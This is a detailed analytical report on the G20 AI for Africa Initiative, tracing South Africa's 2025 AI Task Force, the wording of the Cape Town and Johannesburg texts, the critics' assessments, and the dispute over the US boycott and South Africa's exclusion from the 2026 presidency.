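# The G20 AI for Africa Initiative and South Africa's 2025 Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

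## How South Africa's Task Force produced the initiative

The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform through which the G20 and the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, cooperate on artificial intelligence. It covers computing power, skills, datasets and infrastructure in African countries. The AU developed it with South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025. A G20 task force acknowledged the initiative in Cape Town that September. On 22 November 2025, G20 leaders at the Johannesburg summit welcomed it in a declaration that the United States did not join.

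### How the G20 works

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the AU. Its members account for about 85% of world output and two-thirds of world population, according to the South African presidency's concept note (G20 South Africa Presidency, 2025). The forum has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its decisions do not legally bind members. The presidency rotates each year, and the member holding it sets the agenda and hosts the summit. South Africa held the presidency from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, after Brazil and before the United States. It was the first African country to do so. The AU had become a member only in 2023, during India's presidency.

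The G20's finance ministries and central banks work in the Finance Track. Most other subjects go through the Sherpa Track, named after the sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives who negotiate the summit text. Under the sherpas, officials meet in working groups on subjects such as health, trade and the digital economy, and most of these groups finish the year with a meeting of ministers. A presidency may also create a task force, a temporary group for a subject that cuts across the tracks. South Africa created three, on inclusive growth, food security and AI.

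Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a joint text. If everyone agrees, ministers issue a joint declaration. If not, the presidency can publish a Chair's Statement, a summary of the meeting for which only the chair is responsible. The two can look much alike, and the difference shows mainly in the grammar. The digital ministers of the G20 (2024), meeting in Maceió, Brazil, began their declaration with "We, the G20 Ministers", while the Cape Town texts of 2025 use "the meeting" as their subject nearly throughout.

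The G20 had addressed AI before South Africa's presidency. Under Japan's presidency in 2019, members adopted the G20 AI Principles, on the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI. The 2023 New Delhi leaders' declaration included a passage on harnessing AI responsibly. In 2024, Brazil turned the discussion towards inequality. At Maceió, ministers noted with concern that AI might widen digital divides within and between countries, and called for capacity building, joint research and voluntary technology transfer. Leaders addressed AI again in Rio de Janeiro later that year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, the leaders in Johannesburg reaffirmed the 2019 principles and recalled the commitments from New Delhi and Rio.

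### The Task Force's year

Until 2025 the G20 had dealt with AI mostly in its Digital Economy Working Group. South Africa kept that group and made AI one of the group's four priorities, but also set up the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development, or Task Force Three. The presidency wanted a body with broader reach because AI affects jobs, farming, schools, the environment and finance, which separate working groups handle. The Task Force was meant to bring AI together with data governance (the rules on who may collect, share, use and profit from data) across both the Sherpa Track and the Finance Track.

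The concept note also contained an argument about power. Timcke (2024), in *G20 Task Force 3*, reposted the section in December 2024, the first month of the presidency. In it the South Africans warned that the global South could become a place where others extract data and hire cheap digital labour, while it imports the finished products. The obstacles they listed included unequal access to infrastructure, market concentration, a small pool of AI talent and weak regulation. They promised an "AI for Africa" initiative, a Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF) to help countries write AI policy, two workshops, and a high-level statement that would commit the G20 to ethical and resource-efficient AI.

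The foreign ministers met in February 2025. The chair also issued the summary of that meeting alone, and it records support for the presidency's plans, including Task Force Three (G20, 2025). The Task Force's first meeting, held by video, was postponed from mid-February to the last week of the month.

In April the delegates met in Gqeberha, Eastern Cape, directly after the Digital Economy Working Group's meeting. Deputy communications minister Mondli Gungubele opened the session with a speech, *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development*, in which he asked delegates to give data governance the attention it deserved as the foundation of AI. He named three South African departments involved in the work: communications, science and foreign affairs.

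By the third meeting, scheduled for 13 and 14 June in Hoedspruit, Limpopo province, Deputy Minister Gungubele wanted the Task Force to have a larger role. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, he called it the "nerve centre" for monitoring how every G20 working group handled AI. Delegates would map where AI mattered in each sector and keep the language consistent across all the G20's texts. His example was a hackathon that the tourism working group had proposed. The calendar set a fourth meeting for Cape Town in mid-September, followed by a meeting of ministers.

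Accounts of the workshops differ slightly. The concept note lists two, one on data governance and one on ethical uses of AI. *G20 Task Force Three*, Harmse's article in the South African magazine *Farmer's Weekly*, adds a third on how AI could support research across Africa. The Chair's Statements of both the Task Force and the working group mention a further workshop on generative AI and cheap, convincing deepfakes. It probably originated with the working group, since that group's AI programme included information integrity and deepfakes. The working group also ran a virtual workshop on AI and inequality on 4 and 5 June.

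Knowledge partners, outside organisations that a presidency invites to supply research and text, did much of the drafting. The Task Force's partners were UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the African Development Bank, the University of Pretoria and Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. UNESCO wrote a toolkit on data governance and a brief on training civil servants. The AU, the UN office and Research ICT Africa wrote the paper on data governance priorities that accompanied the workshop.

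### Who designed the initiative

South Africa first proposed the AI for Africa Initiative in its concept note of December 2024, as a way to speed up the AU's Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council had adopted in July 2024.

In April 2025 the initiative was still at an early stage. Communications minister Solly Malatsi told delegates in Gqeberha that South Africa was "working with partners to launch" it (*Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*). He expected it to pool support from G20 members, UNESCO, the ITU and African institutions. The same month, Opp and Massally (2025) of UNDP wrote in *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure* that the presidency and the AU aimed to build "the necessary coalitions and plans" that year.

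By the end of September, South Africa had shifted the credit to the AU, naming it in the Chair's Statement as the developer, in collaboration with the presidency. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, likewise commended the AU's efforts in developing the initiative. The AU's own documents do little to clarify who developed it. The African Union's press release, *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), covers a dialogue held in Addis Ababa that May under the banner "AI for Africa". The participants made much the same commitments (infrastructure, datasets, compute, skills and research), but the release does not mention the similarly named G20 initiative. In the AU's keynote at Cape Town, the deputy chairperson of its Commission asked for support for the initiative but did not say who had drawn it up. The fairest reading is that South Africa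 and the AU wrote it jointly, with South Africa supplying the proposal and the G20 forum and the AU supplying the underlying strategy, though it remains unclear who wrote which part.

The aims shifted slightly over time. The concept note lists talent, employment, digital and computer infrastructure, ethical policy and capacity building. Malatsi added datasets and referred to "African and other developing countries". Harmse, summarising the Task Force's own concept note, adds research and training programmes for African women. By September, the core list was compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models), talent, datasets and infrastructure, and it no longer included employment.

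The concept note provides for "voluntary and in-kind commitments" from G20 members and companies, with backing from UNESCO, the ITU, the ILO and the World Bank. It gives the initiative no governing body, secretariat, budget or timetable, and Harmse's summary mentions none. According to the South Centre, an "AI for Africa Fund" was being explored by the time the initiative was launched.

### Cape Town, September 2025

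The year's last digital meetings took place at Cape Town's convention centre. The working group negotiated from 22 to 25 September, the digital economy ministers met on 29 September, and the Task Force held its ministerial meeting on 30 September. Opening the Task Force meeting, Malatsi warned that AI without strong oversight could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust", iAfrica reported.

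The AI for Africa Conference, where South Africa and the AU launched the initiative, began the same afternoon. South Africa hosted it with support from UNESCO. The United Nations' *High-Level AI for Africa Conference* (2025) lists three hours of sessions on 30 September, and the United Nations programme for 1 October lists three more. In the AU's speech, *Keynote Statement*, Selma Malika Haddadi said that Africans were no longer willing only to consume AI designed elsewhere, and called for investment in computing power and in AI systems fluent in local languages. Haddadi added that sovereignty meant entering partnerships "from a position of strength", not isolation.

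Delegates mainly discussed how to raise technical and financial resources for infrastructure, training and policy, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025), an account from Germany's development ministry. The ministry expressed strong interest in the "formal commitments made by G20 members", but its account does not list any.

### The Chair's Statement

The ministerial meeting produced the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a seven-page Chair's Statement. It opens with the general positions that every jurisdiction may regulate AI as it sees fit within international law and that developing countries should take a meaningful part in global AI governance. The chair then addresses five themes before turning to the initiative and TPAF near the end.

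Data governance comes first, and the chair calls it "an imperative" for trustworthy and equitable AI. The substance is in an annex on the data governance workshop, which argues that access to good data in many languages determines who can build useful AI, and that data rules also settle consent and compensation for rights holders. The annex also contains the statement's most pointed request, in which participants encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development, "including where they extract data value". This means that a company that profits from a country's data should put something back into that country's AI. The annex doesn't specify how much, in what form or under whose supervision. It also reports only what the "dialogues" encouraged, which is weaker than a position of the ministers.

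The meeting supported using safe and trustworthy AI to improve public services and make government more efficient, provided that governments respect human rights and stay transparent and accountable. Civil servants would need digital skills as well as knowledge of their own field.

The research theme covers cooperation between countries on better computing infrastructure, accessible datasets, training, funding mechanisms and joint scientific programmes. Open-source software and shared data "can be helpful" to local AI ecosystems when provided on voluntary and mutually agreed terms.

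Information integrity gets one paragraph, mostly on deepfakes. Workshop participants had considered how to detect false content and how AI applications and social media platforms could watermark and label it. The two Cape Town statements differ by one word here. The Task Force's chair wrote that "some G20 members" had taken part in the workshop, while the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) statement, from the day before, has "the G20 members".

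The fifth theme, languages and Indigenous knowledge, is more specific. The chair calls high-quality datasets in indigenous and local languages essential, but sets conditions on access to them, including respect for traditional knowledge, local ownership, privacy and fair payment. The chair also says developers should respect the cultural heritage of Indigenous Peoples at every stage of an AI system's life. These conditions guard against the danger that a campaign for more African-language data will simply give foreign companies another source of free material.

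The result is milder than the concept note. The presidency had wanted to move away from an "exploitative model of data ownership" and towards community control. The Chair's Statement doesn't include that phrase or mention market concentration. The annex instead refers to "data free flow with trust", an established G20 term for moving data across borders under agreed protections. The South Centre (2025) nonetheless backed the statement at the ministerial meeting and praised the passage on each country's right to regulate.

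### Why there was no joint declaration

South Africa had planned a joint text. As late as June, Gungubele spoke of contributing to "the final G20 ministerial declaration". Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It covers the digital economy ministers' text, which the Task Force attached to its own as Annex 1. Delegates went through that draft paragraph by paragraph over four days. No US representative attended in person. In a virtual statement at the start, US representatives disagreed with substantial portions of the text, saw little value in line-by-line negotiation, and recommended that South Africa issue a Chair's Statement. The other delegations continued and reached agreement, but the US representative "effectively vetoed" the agreed text at the ministerial meeting on 29 September.

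The Americans are the named objector to that text, though Research ICT Africa does not specify which passages they rejected. No source describes the negotiation of the Task Force's own text of the following day or names a member that objected to it. The same objection very likely decided the outcome of both, since the meetings were a day apart and had the same chair and members, but this is an inference.

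Research ICT Africa's second account, *RIA responds to G20 issue statements*, is less specific. It says that unnamed "key G20 Member States" did not support South Africa's agenda, and it calls the outcome a "collapsed compromise". The plural may refer to what happened before the veto. According to the think tank's first account, the negotiators who did take part had already weakened much of the language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the Global South, and preferred to reuse wording from earlier presidencies. The published texts support this, as both Cape Town statements commit to "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly" AI policy, wording that the ministers at Maceió had used a year earlier.

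Research ICT Africa had written issue papers behind the original draft, which partly explains its regret. It is still right about the sequence. The delegates softened the text to win everyone's agreement but failed to get it, and by then it was too late to restore the stronger wording. South Africa published the softened version as its own. The list of annexes to the digital ministers' statement still contains a drafting comment, marked "EU", about mismatched numbering.

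## What the leaders' text promises, and whether voluntary wording is worth anything

Less than eight weeks after the Cape Town meeting, the G20 leaders issued a declaration (G20, 2025) in which four of the 122 paragraphs are about AI. These are paragraphs 44 to 47 in the G20's official PDF and 1 to 4 in the University of Toronto's web copy, which restarts its numbering under each heading.

### The four AI paragraphs

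Paragraph 44 is mostly courtesy. The leaders welcome the Task Force's work, commend South Africa for its leadership and repeat that AI could help reduce inequality.

In paragraph 45, which sets out general policy, the leaders reaffirm the 2019 AI Principles and say they will promote international cooperation so that countries share AI's benefits fairly and limit its risks. They list a dozen or so matters that "must be addressed", from human rights and transparency to privacy and data governance, but don't say who should address them or how. They copied the list word for word from the Rio declaration of the G20 (2024). Data governance comes last in the list, although it appears in the Task Force's name and the section's heading.

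Paragraph 46 covers TPAF, the facility that UNESCO set up under the South African presidency. It is meant to help governments shape their AI policies by drawing on research and other countries' experience. It is therefore an advisory service, and the leaders' description of it doesn't mention chips, data or grants. The Cape Town Chair's Statement says TPAF can help "G20 members and beyond".

The AI for Africa Initiative comes last, in paragraph 47. The leaders welcome the launch of this voluntary platform and call it "multi-stakeholder", which in G20 usage means companies, universities and civil society can take part alongside governments.

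### What paragraph 47 asks for

The leaders name four "key building blocks" for AI in Africa, the first of which is access to computing power. An African university could get this access by renting time on chips in Europe or by using a data centre in its own country. The leaders do not specify which, although the choice affects who earns the money and whose law applies to the data.

The leaders next list talent and training, meaning people who can build, run and study AI systems. They set no number of training places and name no institutions.

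In paragraph 47, the leaders call for datasets that are "high quality and representative". A model trained mainly on English text is likely to work badly in Hausa or Zulu. In Cape Town, the chair had attached conditions to data in local languages, including local ownership and fair payment. The leaders kept the request for data but left out these conditions, so paragraph 47 offers no protection to the communities that would supply it.

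The leaders don't define infrastructure either. It presumably includes data centres, networks and electricity, and electricity may be the hardest to provide. The leaders note elsewhere in the declaration that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity.

The rest of the paragraph is about how to pay for this. The leaders encourage "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources", so a member could give money, send engineers or lend computing time. They also encourage "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", again without a definition. The phrase could mean only that African governments control the data and systems they use, or more broadly that data centres and models are African-owned, which would cost far more. The leaders also want long-term partnerships and investment models that "generate sustainable value on the continent". The idea is that investors should stay,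 along with a good part of the profits, jobs and skills, though the leaders don't say how large a part.

### What it leaves out

Paragraph 47 specifies no amount of money, deadline or contributor. It sets up no secretariat and requires nobody to report on progress. On this wording alone, it would be hard to show in a few years that the initiative had failed.

The usual explanation is that the G20 cannot bind its members. That is true, but it doesn't account for the gaps, because the same leaders were more specific elsewhere in the same declaration:

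- In paragraph 41 they commit to implementing a set of approaches on food security and food prices, and to reviewing progress.
- In paragraph 49 they commend the second phase of the Compact with Africa, a scheme to attract private investment. It runs from 2025 to 2033 and has a World Bank fund open to several donors.
- In paragraph 78 they welcome South Africa's offer to support a framework for finance ministries' work with Africa until 2030, with dedicated resources and annual updates.
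- In paragraph 103 they adopt a 2030 target for reducing the share of young people who are not in work, education or training, and ask the ILO and the OECD to help monitor it.

None of these is legally binding, and neither is the AI for Africa Initiative, but each of these includes something an outsider can check. Paragraph 47 is therefore vague either because negotiators chose to make it so or because they could not agree on anything more specific about AI.

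### How the wording changed after Cape Town

Most of paragraph 47 comes straight from the G20's Chair's Statement of 30 September, though the leaders made several changes.

| Clause | Cape Town Chair's Statement | Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the initiative | "acknowledged" | "welcome the launch" |
| Developer | The AU, with the South African presidency | Nobody named |
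| Form | Voluntary platform | Voluntary platform |
| Compute, talent, datasets, infrastructure | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Money and expertise | Encourages voluntary contributions | Same wording |
| Sovereign AI capabilities | Encouraged, undefined | Same wording |
| Link to the AU's Agenda 2063 | Yes | No |
| TPAF | "welcomed" | "note" |
| Aim of TPAF | Policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest | Policies that draw on global experience and research |

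The G20 has no official scale for these verbs, but diplomats generally rank them from weakest to strongest. To "note" something is to record that it exists, without approving it. To "acknowledge" it is slightly more positive. "Welcome" expresses approval, "endorse" puts the members' authority behind the content, and "commit" is a promise to act. The Johannesburg declaration broadly fits this pattern. The leaders "note" the United Nations negotiations on a tax convention, "endorse" their finance ministers' declaration on debt, and "commit" to carrying out the food security approaches.

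On that scale, the initiative moved up and TPAF moved down. The change to the sentence on computing power matters more than either. The wording in Cape Town was that "we" would promote access, but in Johannesburg the leaders encouraged its promotion without identifying who should do it.

The Cape Town promise was weaker than it looks because it appeared in a Chair's Statement, where "we" committed only South Africa's government. The Johannesburg sentence is less demanding, but leaders backed it. An African ministry looking for money abroad would probably find the Johannesburg sentence more useful.

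Dropping the AU's name may have been harmless, since the AU took part in the talks as a G20 member, but the declaration now identifies no organisation as responsible for running the platform. The leaders also removed the link to Agenda 2063, the AU's 50-year development plan, which was the closest thing the passage had to a set of goals.

### The case for the text

President Cyril Ramaphosa called the whole declaration "more than words", according to Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025). He said that South Africa had put the priorities of Africa and the global South at the heart of the G20's agenda, and that the declaration was a collective commitment to improve people's lives. For the initiative, this means an African proposal reached the leaders' text within a year.

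Haddadi had made the AU's argument about who sets the terms in Cape Town. Some of that argument appears in paragraph 47 of the G20 text, especially in the words "Africa-centric" and "sovereign".

At the ministerial meeting, the South Centre argued that a collective G20 commitment would help to narrow the AI divide. In its view, the Task Force's work reflected priorities that developing-country members had championed, and echoed the statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. However, the South Centre was responding to the September text, which made a firmer promise on access than the leaders' text did.

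Supporters can also point to how the G20 normally gets results. One diplomat quoted in allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* called it a "ginger group", a small body that prods larger ones, such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, into decisions. The G20 itself will not buy data centres, but its members and the development banks in which they hold shares could, and applicants for that money can now cite a paragraph that the leaders approved.

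The Task Force itself is a small precedent for voluntary wording being followed by action. In paragraph 79 of the Rio declaration, leaders said they looked forward to discussions in a high-level initiative or task force on AI under South Africa's presidency. This obliged nobody to act, but South Africa set up the Task Force. The evidence is modest because South Africa already wanted to act and the cost was low. Computing power, by contrast, is expensive, and the governments that would have to pay for it are mostly not African.

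Some supporters claim more than the text contains. The leaders did not commit to expanding computing power or talent, and they only noted TPAF. But SADC (2025), the regional bloc for southern Africa, listed the initiative and TPAF among the summit's commitments and described the initiative as a means to "expand computing power and talent across the continent".

### The critics, and what can be said in reply

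The most detailed criticism comes from the Institute for Economic Justice, an activist economic policy think tank in Johannesburg. Its staff sat in on the negotiations at various stages as an official resource partner to South Africa's sherpa team, so Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026) write partly as insiders in *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*. They call the presidency "a massive diplomatic success" for getting a declaration at all, after 23 extra hours of talks in the final sherpa meetings, but they find the AI section "institutionally cautious and operationally weak". They had wanted a more progressive text from the start, so they judge the result by a high standard.

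Ramburuth and colleagues' general complaint is about accountability, and they quote Professor Danny Bradlow, who found the declaration "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable". Bradlow accepts that summit statements are often general but considers this one an extreme example. A defender could reply that a forum working by consensus, with no power of enforcement, cannot produce anything else, and Ramburuth and colleagues accept much of this. Bradlow's judgement fits the AI section well but is a little too severe for the whole declaration, which includes a youth employment target and promises a review on food.

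They support the complaint with word counts. "Voluntary" appears 27 times in the Johannesburg declaration, against 8 in Rio and 30 in New Delhi. The Johannesburg figure is correct, but six of the 27 uses are in the titles of documents, such as the Voluntary Energy Security Toolkit, and only two are in the AI section. Rio's AI paragraphs don't contain the word. The Johannesburg text is also longer, with 122 paragraphs to Rio's 85, although it still uses the word at more than double Rio's rate. New Delhi had the highest count, so the word can't be a simple sign of South Africa's difficulties in 2025.

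The word "voluntary" was not necessarily a concession in the AI paragraphs either. South Africa's own concept note had proposed "voluntary and in-kind commitments" to the initiative a year earlier. The larger retreat was the change from "commitments" to "contributions" by November. "Voluntary" changes little in paragraph 47, since no G20 text could have forced a government to pay. It has more practical effect in the declaration's language on technology transfer, which Ramburuth and colleagues object to because it lets intellectual property rules keep technology out of developing countries' reach.

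The count that favours South Africa also appears inconsistent. Ramburuth and colleagues report 52 mentions of Africa in the Johannesburg text, against 14 in Rio's. The Johannesburg figure comes to about 52 only if "South Africa" is excluded, but Rio's 14 include four references to South Africa or its presidency. Excluding those as well widens the gap to roughly 52 to 10. Six of the 52 are in paragraph 47. A summit in Africa could be expected to mention the continent more often, and more mentions of a subject don't necessarily bring new commitments. "Debt" appears 28 times in the Johannesburg text, up from 10 in Rio's, yet the institute's own report finds no new commitments on debt relief.

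Critics also make a more specific charge, that the leaders lost ground on the digital divide and on workers. In Rio, leaders linked AI to the growing digital divides within and between countries and called for developing countries to get help with this. They also recognised that AI could threaten workers' rights and well-being, encouraged companies to consult staff before introducing it, and welcomed a plan by labour ministers for guidelines on AI at work. The critics are partly right about the digital divide. Paragraph 108 of the Johannesburg declaration renews the pledge to halve the digital gender gap by 2030 and to support affordable digital infrastructure in developing countries, but it is about connectivity and no longer makes the link with AI. The critics are right about workers, since none of the declaration's passages on decent work and labour rights concerns AI.

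The institute's list omits another loss. In Rio, leaders promised to further discussions "on international governance for AI". The corresponding sentence in the Johannesburg text drops those words and refers instead to discussions about unlocking AI's potential, sharing its benefits and reducing its risks. Leaders also reaffirmed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in Rio but not in Johannesburg. Ramburuth and colleagues object that the words "alongside other relevant existing fora" weaken the role of the United Nations. Rio's text had almost the same phrase, so that weakness predates South Africa's presidency.

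They also doubt whether some of the African initiatives are really African. They criticise the finance ministries' framework because international organisations did its preparatory analysis, which implies that nobody asked a pan-African body for one. The AI for Africa Initiative has a stronger claim to be African than the finance framework does, because the AU helped design it and its aim from the beginning was to advance the AU's own AI strategy. However, African authorship doesn't bring in foreign money.

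### Scores, and the record on earlier promises

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades summits in several ways, and the grades are easy to misread. *2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met* (Kaur and Wu, 2025) grades how closely the summit's declaration matched goals that analysts had written beforehand. The analysts wrote four to six goals for each subject in the style of a G20 communiqué, drawing on the presidency's priorities, earlier commitments and their own judgement of what the world needs.

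The analysts gave the digital economy a B, or 76%, slightly above the 74% average for all subjects. Its best mark, an A+, was for renewing old pledges on the digital divide. The goal on AI governance got only a C+, and none of the five goals concerned computing power or datasets in Africa. The analysts did not quote paragraph 47 in their digital grading, so the B is not a judgment of the initiative. Their method also measures words rather than delivery. Under it, the United States scored 70% on its own priorities at a summit it boycotted.

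*The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) ranked the meeting 11th of the 20 regular summits, with an average grade of B. The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments, more than the usual 171, but judged most of them weak because they largely continued existing work. Very few included a duty to monitor and report.

The group also checks whether members keep their promises. In New Delhi in 2023, leaders undertook to promote international cooperation and discussions on AI governance. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members it assessed full marks, but the standard was low. A member had to do something to promote cooperation and something to further discussion of governance. Under the scoring rules, "promote" could mean supporting or renewing an old effort, and verbal affirmation could count. The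 evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference and a United Nations resolution that passed by consensus.

Full compliance with that one promise is weak evidence that the Johannesburg commitments will be kept. The G20 Research Group put American compliance with the priority commitments it assessed from Rio at 27%, which it called historically low. Donald Trump was president for most of the monitoring period. That figure isn't specific to AI, but the group also expected little delivery on the Johannesburg commitments.

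Paragraph 47 would be easy to satisfy by the New Delhi standard. A member could pay for one training course and claim to have encouraged AI talent in Africa. *G20 Commitments to Africa* (2025), a South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) handbook on the G20's promises since 2008, recommends measuring developmental outcomes instead. For this initiative, that would mean counting things like hours of computing time, usable datasets and trained engineers, but the leaders assigned nobody to do so.

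## Whether the declaration speaks for the G20 without the United States

An African ministry that cites paragraph 47 to a funder relies on it as the position of the whole G20. The United States told South Africa a week before the summit that it would not accept any joint text presented as the G20's position, and Argentina, which did attend, refused to join the declaration. Both governments said that the G20 had no consensus.

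### The boycott and the adoption

The American withdrawal began in February 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio refused to attend the foreign ministers' meeting in Johannesburg. He objected to the South African presidency's theme of solidarity, equality and sustainability, which he equated with diversity programmes and climate change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Snubs G-20 Meeting Citing South Africa's Focus on Equality* (2025). President Donald Trump first planned to send his vice president to the November summit, then announced that no American official would go. In *Statement by US President Donald Trump on Truth Social* (2025), he cited the alleged killing of white Afrikaners and seizure of their farms. These allegations are widely discredited, as Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025) noted.

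On 15 November the US embassy wrote in a diplomatic note, "We cannot support consensus on any documents negotiated under your Presidency," according to New Vision's *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20*. Washington would accept only a Chair's Statement that recorded the absence of consensus. BusinessTech's *United States sends a stern warning to South Africa* reports that Washington would also stay out of the preparatory talks.

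Fabricius (2025) reported in *US makes clear it will oppose a G20 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration* that several other members were wary of defying Washington so openly and believed the principle of consensus must not be broken. One diplomat expected a Chair's Statement that identified the points on which everyone agreed. South Africa insisted on a declaration, and the sherpas, who had been negotiating since Sunday, agreed on a text at 8.30 on Friday morning after working through the night (Fabricius, 2025).

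Leaders normally adopt their declaration at the end of a summit. Ramaphosa moved the adoption to the start, on the morning of Saturday 22 November, telling leaders there was "overwhelming consensus" for doing so. According to *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20*, an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, they adopted the text without objection, and Argentina's rejection, which Ramaphosa had hoped to pre-empt, came only afterwards. Arab News, however, reported that he noted Argentina's objection and went ahead. If so, even the members in the room had not all agreed.

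Foreign minister Pablo Quirno represented Argentina in place of President Javier Milei. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025) cites a breach of the consensus rule and disagreement over geopolitical passages. The Citizen's *'Argentina cannot support G20 Leaders' Summit declaration'* reports that Quirno's main example was the treatment of the Middle East conflict. Neither objection concerns AI. Argentina was the only country present to reject the text, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina only attendee to reject G20 declaration, citing Palestine, geopolitics*.

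No American was there to receive the gavel when Ramaphosa closed the summit on 23 November, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *G20 summit in South Africa ends with glaring U.S. absence* (2025). The United States had offered to send its chargé d'affaires, but South Africa considered it a breach of protocol for a president to hand over to a junior embassy official.

### Whether the objection was about AI

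The South African broadcaster eNCA said the United States "largely" boycotted South Africa's G20 presidency, but American representatives made the virtual statement to the digital working group in September. Rubio later complained that South Africa had ignored American objections to draft communiqués and blocked American contributions to negotiations, which implies that US officials took part in some of them. It is unclear whether they attended any of the Task Force's meetings.

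Their objections are clearer. In its note, the embassy ruled out every document of the presidency, whatever its subject. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Rubio (2025) named climate change, diversity and inclusion, and "aid dependency" as the faults of South Africa's working groups. He didn't mention the Task Force, the AI for Africa Initiative or any passage on AI, but he did list AI among the changes that a better G20 would help the world economy confront.

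The initiative therefore seems to have lacked American support because of disputes over other issues. The United States might still have rejected paragraph 47 on its own, since Rubio could easily have seen a request for voluntary funding to build computing capacity in Africa as more aid dependency.

### The two cases

The United States objected on procedural and political grounds. A senior Trump administration official said it was a "longstanding G20 tradition" to issue only texts that all members support, and called South Africa's departure from it shameful. Rubio said South Africa's presidency had pursued "radical agendas that have nothing to do with economic growth". On this view, a chair can't rewrite the forum's purpose over a member's objections and then publish the result in that member's name.

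South Africa's foreign ministry spokesman, Chrispin Phiri, replied that the United States had lost its role in the conclusions by staying away. He called the American demand "coercion by absentia" and a recipe for paralysis. Foreign minister Ronald Lamola said that the G20 has 21 equal members and that those who had come to Johannesburg had decided. Sidiropoulos (2025), the head of SAIIA, agreed in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* that the declaration's adoption showed no state can gain a veto by excluding itself.

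G20 practice supports South Africa only in part. The G20 Research Group describes the forum as an informal consensus body in which no member holds a formal veto. Since the Bali summit of 2022, members who object to a passage have sometimes recorded their disagreement in a footnote or a separate statement and accepted the rest. Argentina did much the same at Rio in 2024. President Milei's office attacked proposals on regulating social media and on state action against hunger but said it would not block adoption, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei voices dissent as Argentina rejects parts of G20 draft final declaration*. In July 2025, development ministers under South Africa's presidency adopted texts by consensus while Argentina reserved its position on certain elements.

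In each of those cases the dissenter objected to parts of a text but let it pass. At Johannesburg one member rejected any joint text and another refused to join the proposed one. That made two objectors, the number it usually takes to stop a passage by the G20 Research Group's rule of thumb.

No member had boycotted a whole summit before. South Africa's argument is partly sensible, since otherwise a government could get more by staying at home than by negotiating. But the United States had also objected in writing a week earlier, and Lamola's point about absence doesn't address that objection. The American position has a weakness too, because a government that refuses in advance to support any document gives the others nothing to negotiate about.

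The declaration's opening words, "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", only partly show whom it speaks for. They attribute the text to those who attended, which excludes the United States but not Argentina, whose foreign minister was in the room. They can't be a strict list of supporters either, because the presidents of China, Russia and Mexico also stayed away, but their governments took part and did not reject the text.

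The declaration is best read as the position of 19 of the G20's 21 members, excluding the two that objected. An African official can fairly quote paragraph 47 to the German, Chinese or Brazilian government. It carries little weight with the US government, and John Kirton of the G20 Research Group had predicted before the summit that American officials would not feel bound by such a text. The lack of American support is a serious gap for this initiative because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is based in the United States.

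### South Africa's exclusion in 2026

The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and refused to invite South Africa to any of its meetings. Rubio wrote that South Africa would have a seat once it had "made the tough decisions needed to fix its broken system". He invited Poland, which he called one of the world's 20 largest economies. At the end of October 2026, the list for the Miami summit, due on 14 and 15 December, still omitted South Africa and included Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

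South Africa answered that it belongs to the G20 "in its own name and right", as quoted in IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026). Precedent supports this position. Western members wanted to remove Russia in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, but failed because other members disagreed. The exclusion also breaks the troika, the arrangement under which the past, present and next presidencies work together. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* warns that without the troika, the forum will depend more on the preferences of whoever holds the presidency. The exclusion directly hurts the AI for Africa Initiative because South Africa, which proposed it, had no seat from which to raise it.

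Few members objected to South Africa's exclusion from US meetings. In September Lamola said he was disappointed by their silence, but that South Africa would not gatecrash meetings or press others to boycott them, according to Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings*. In October German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for South Africa to be invited to Miami, and China's foreign ministry publicly backed the country's continued participation.

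The agenda also shrank. South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings, 25 of them at ministerial or similar level. The American programme had four ministerial meetings, according to allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026). Four working groups covered deregulation, energy, trade and innovation, and AI came under innovation.

### The Chapel Hill statement

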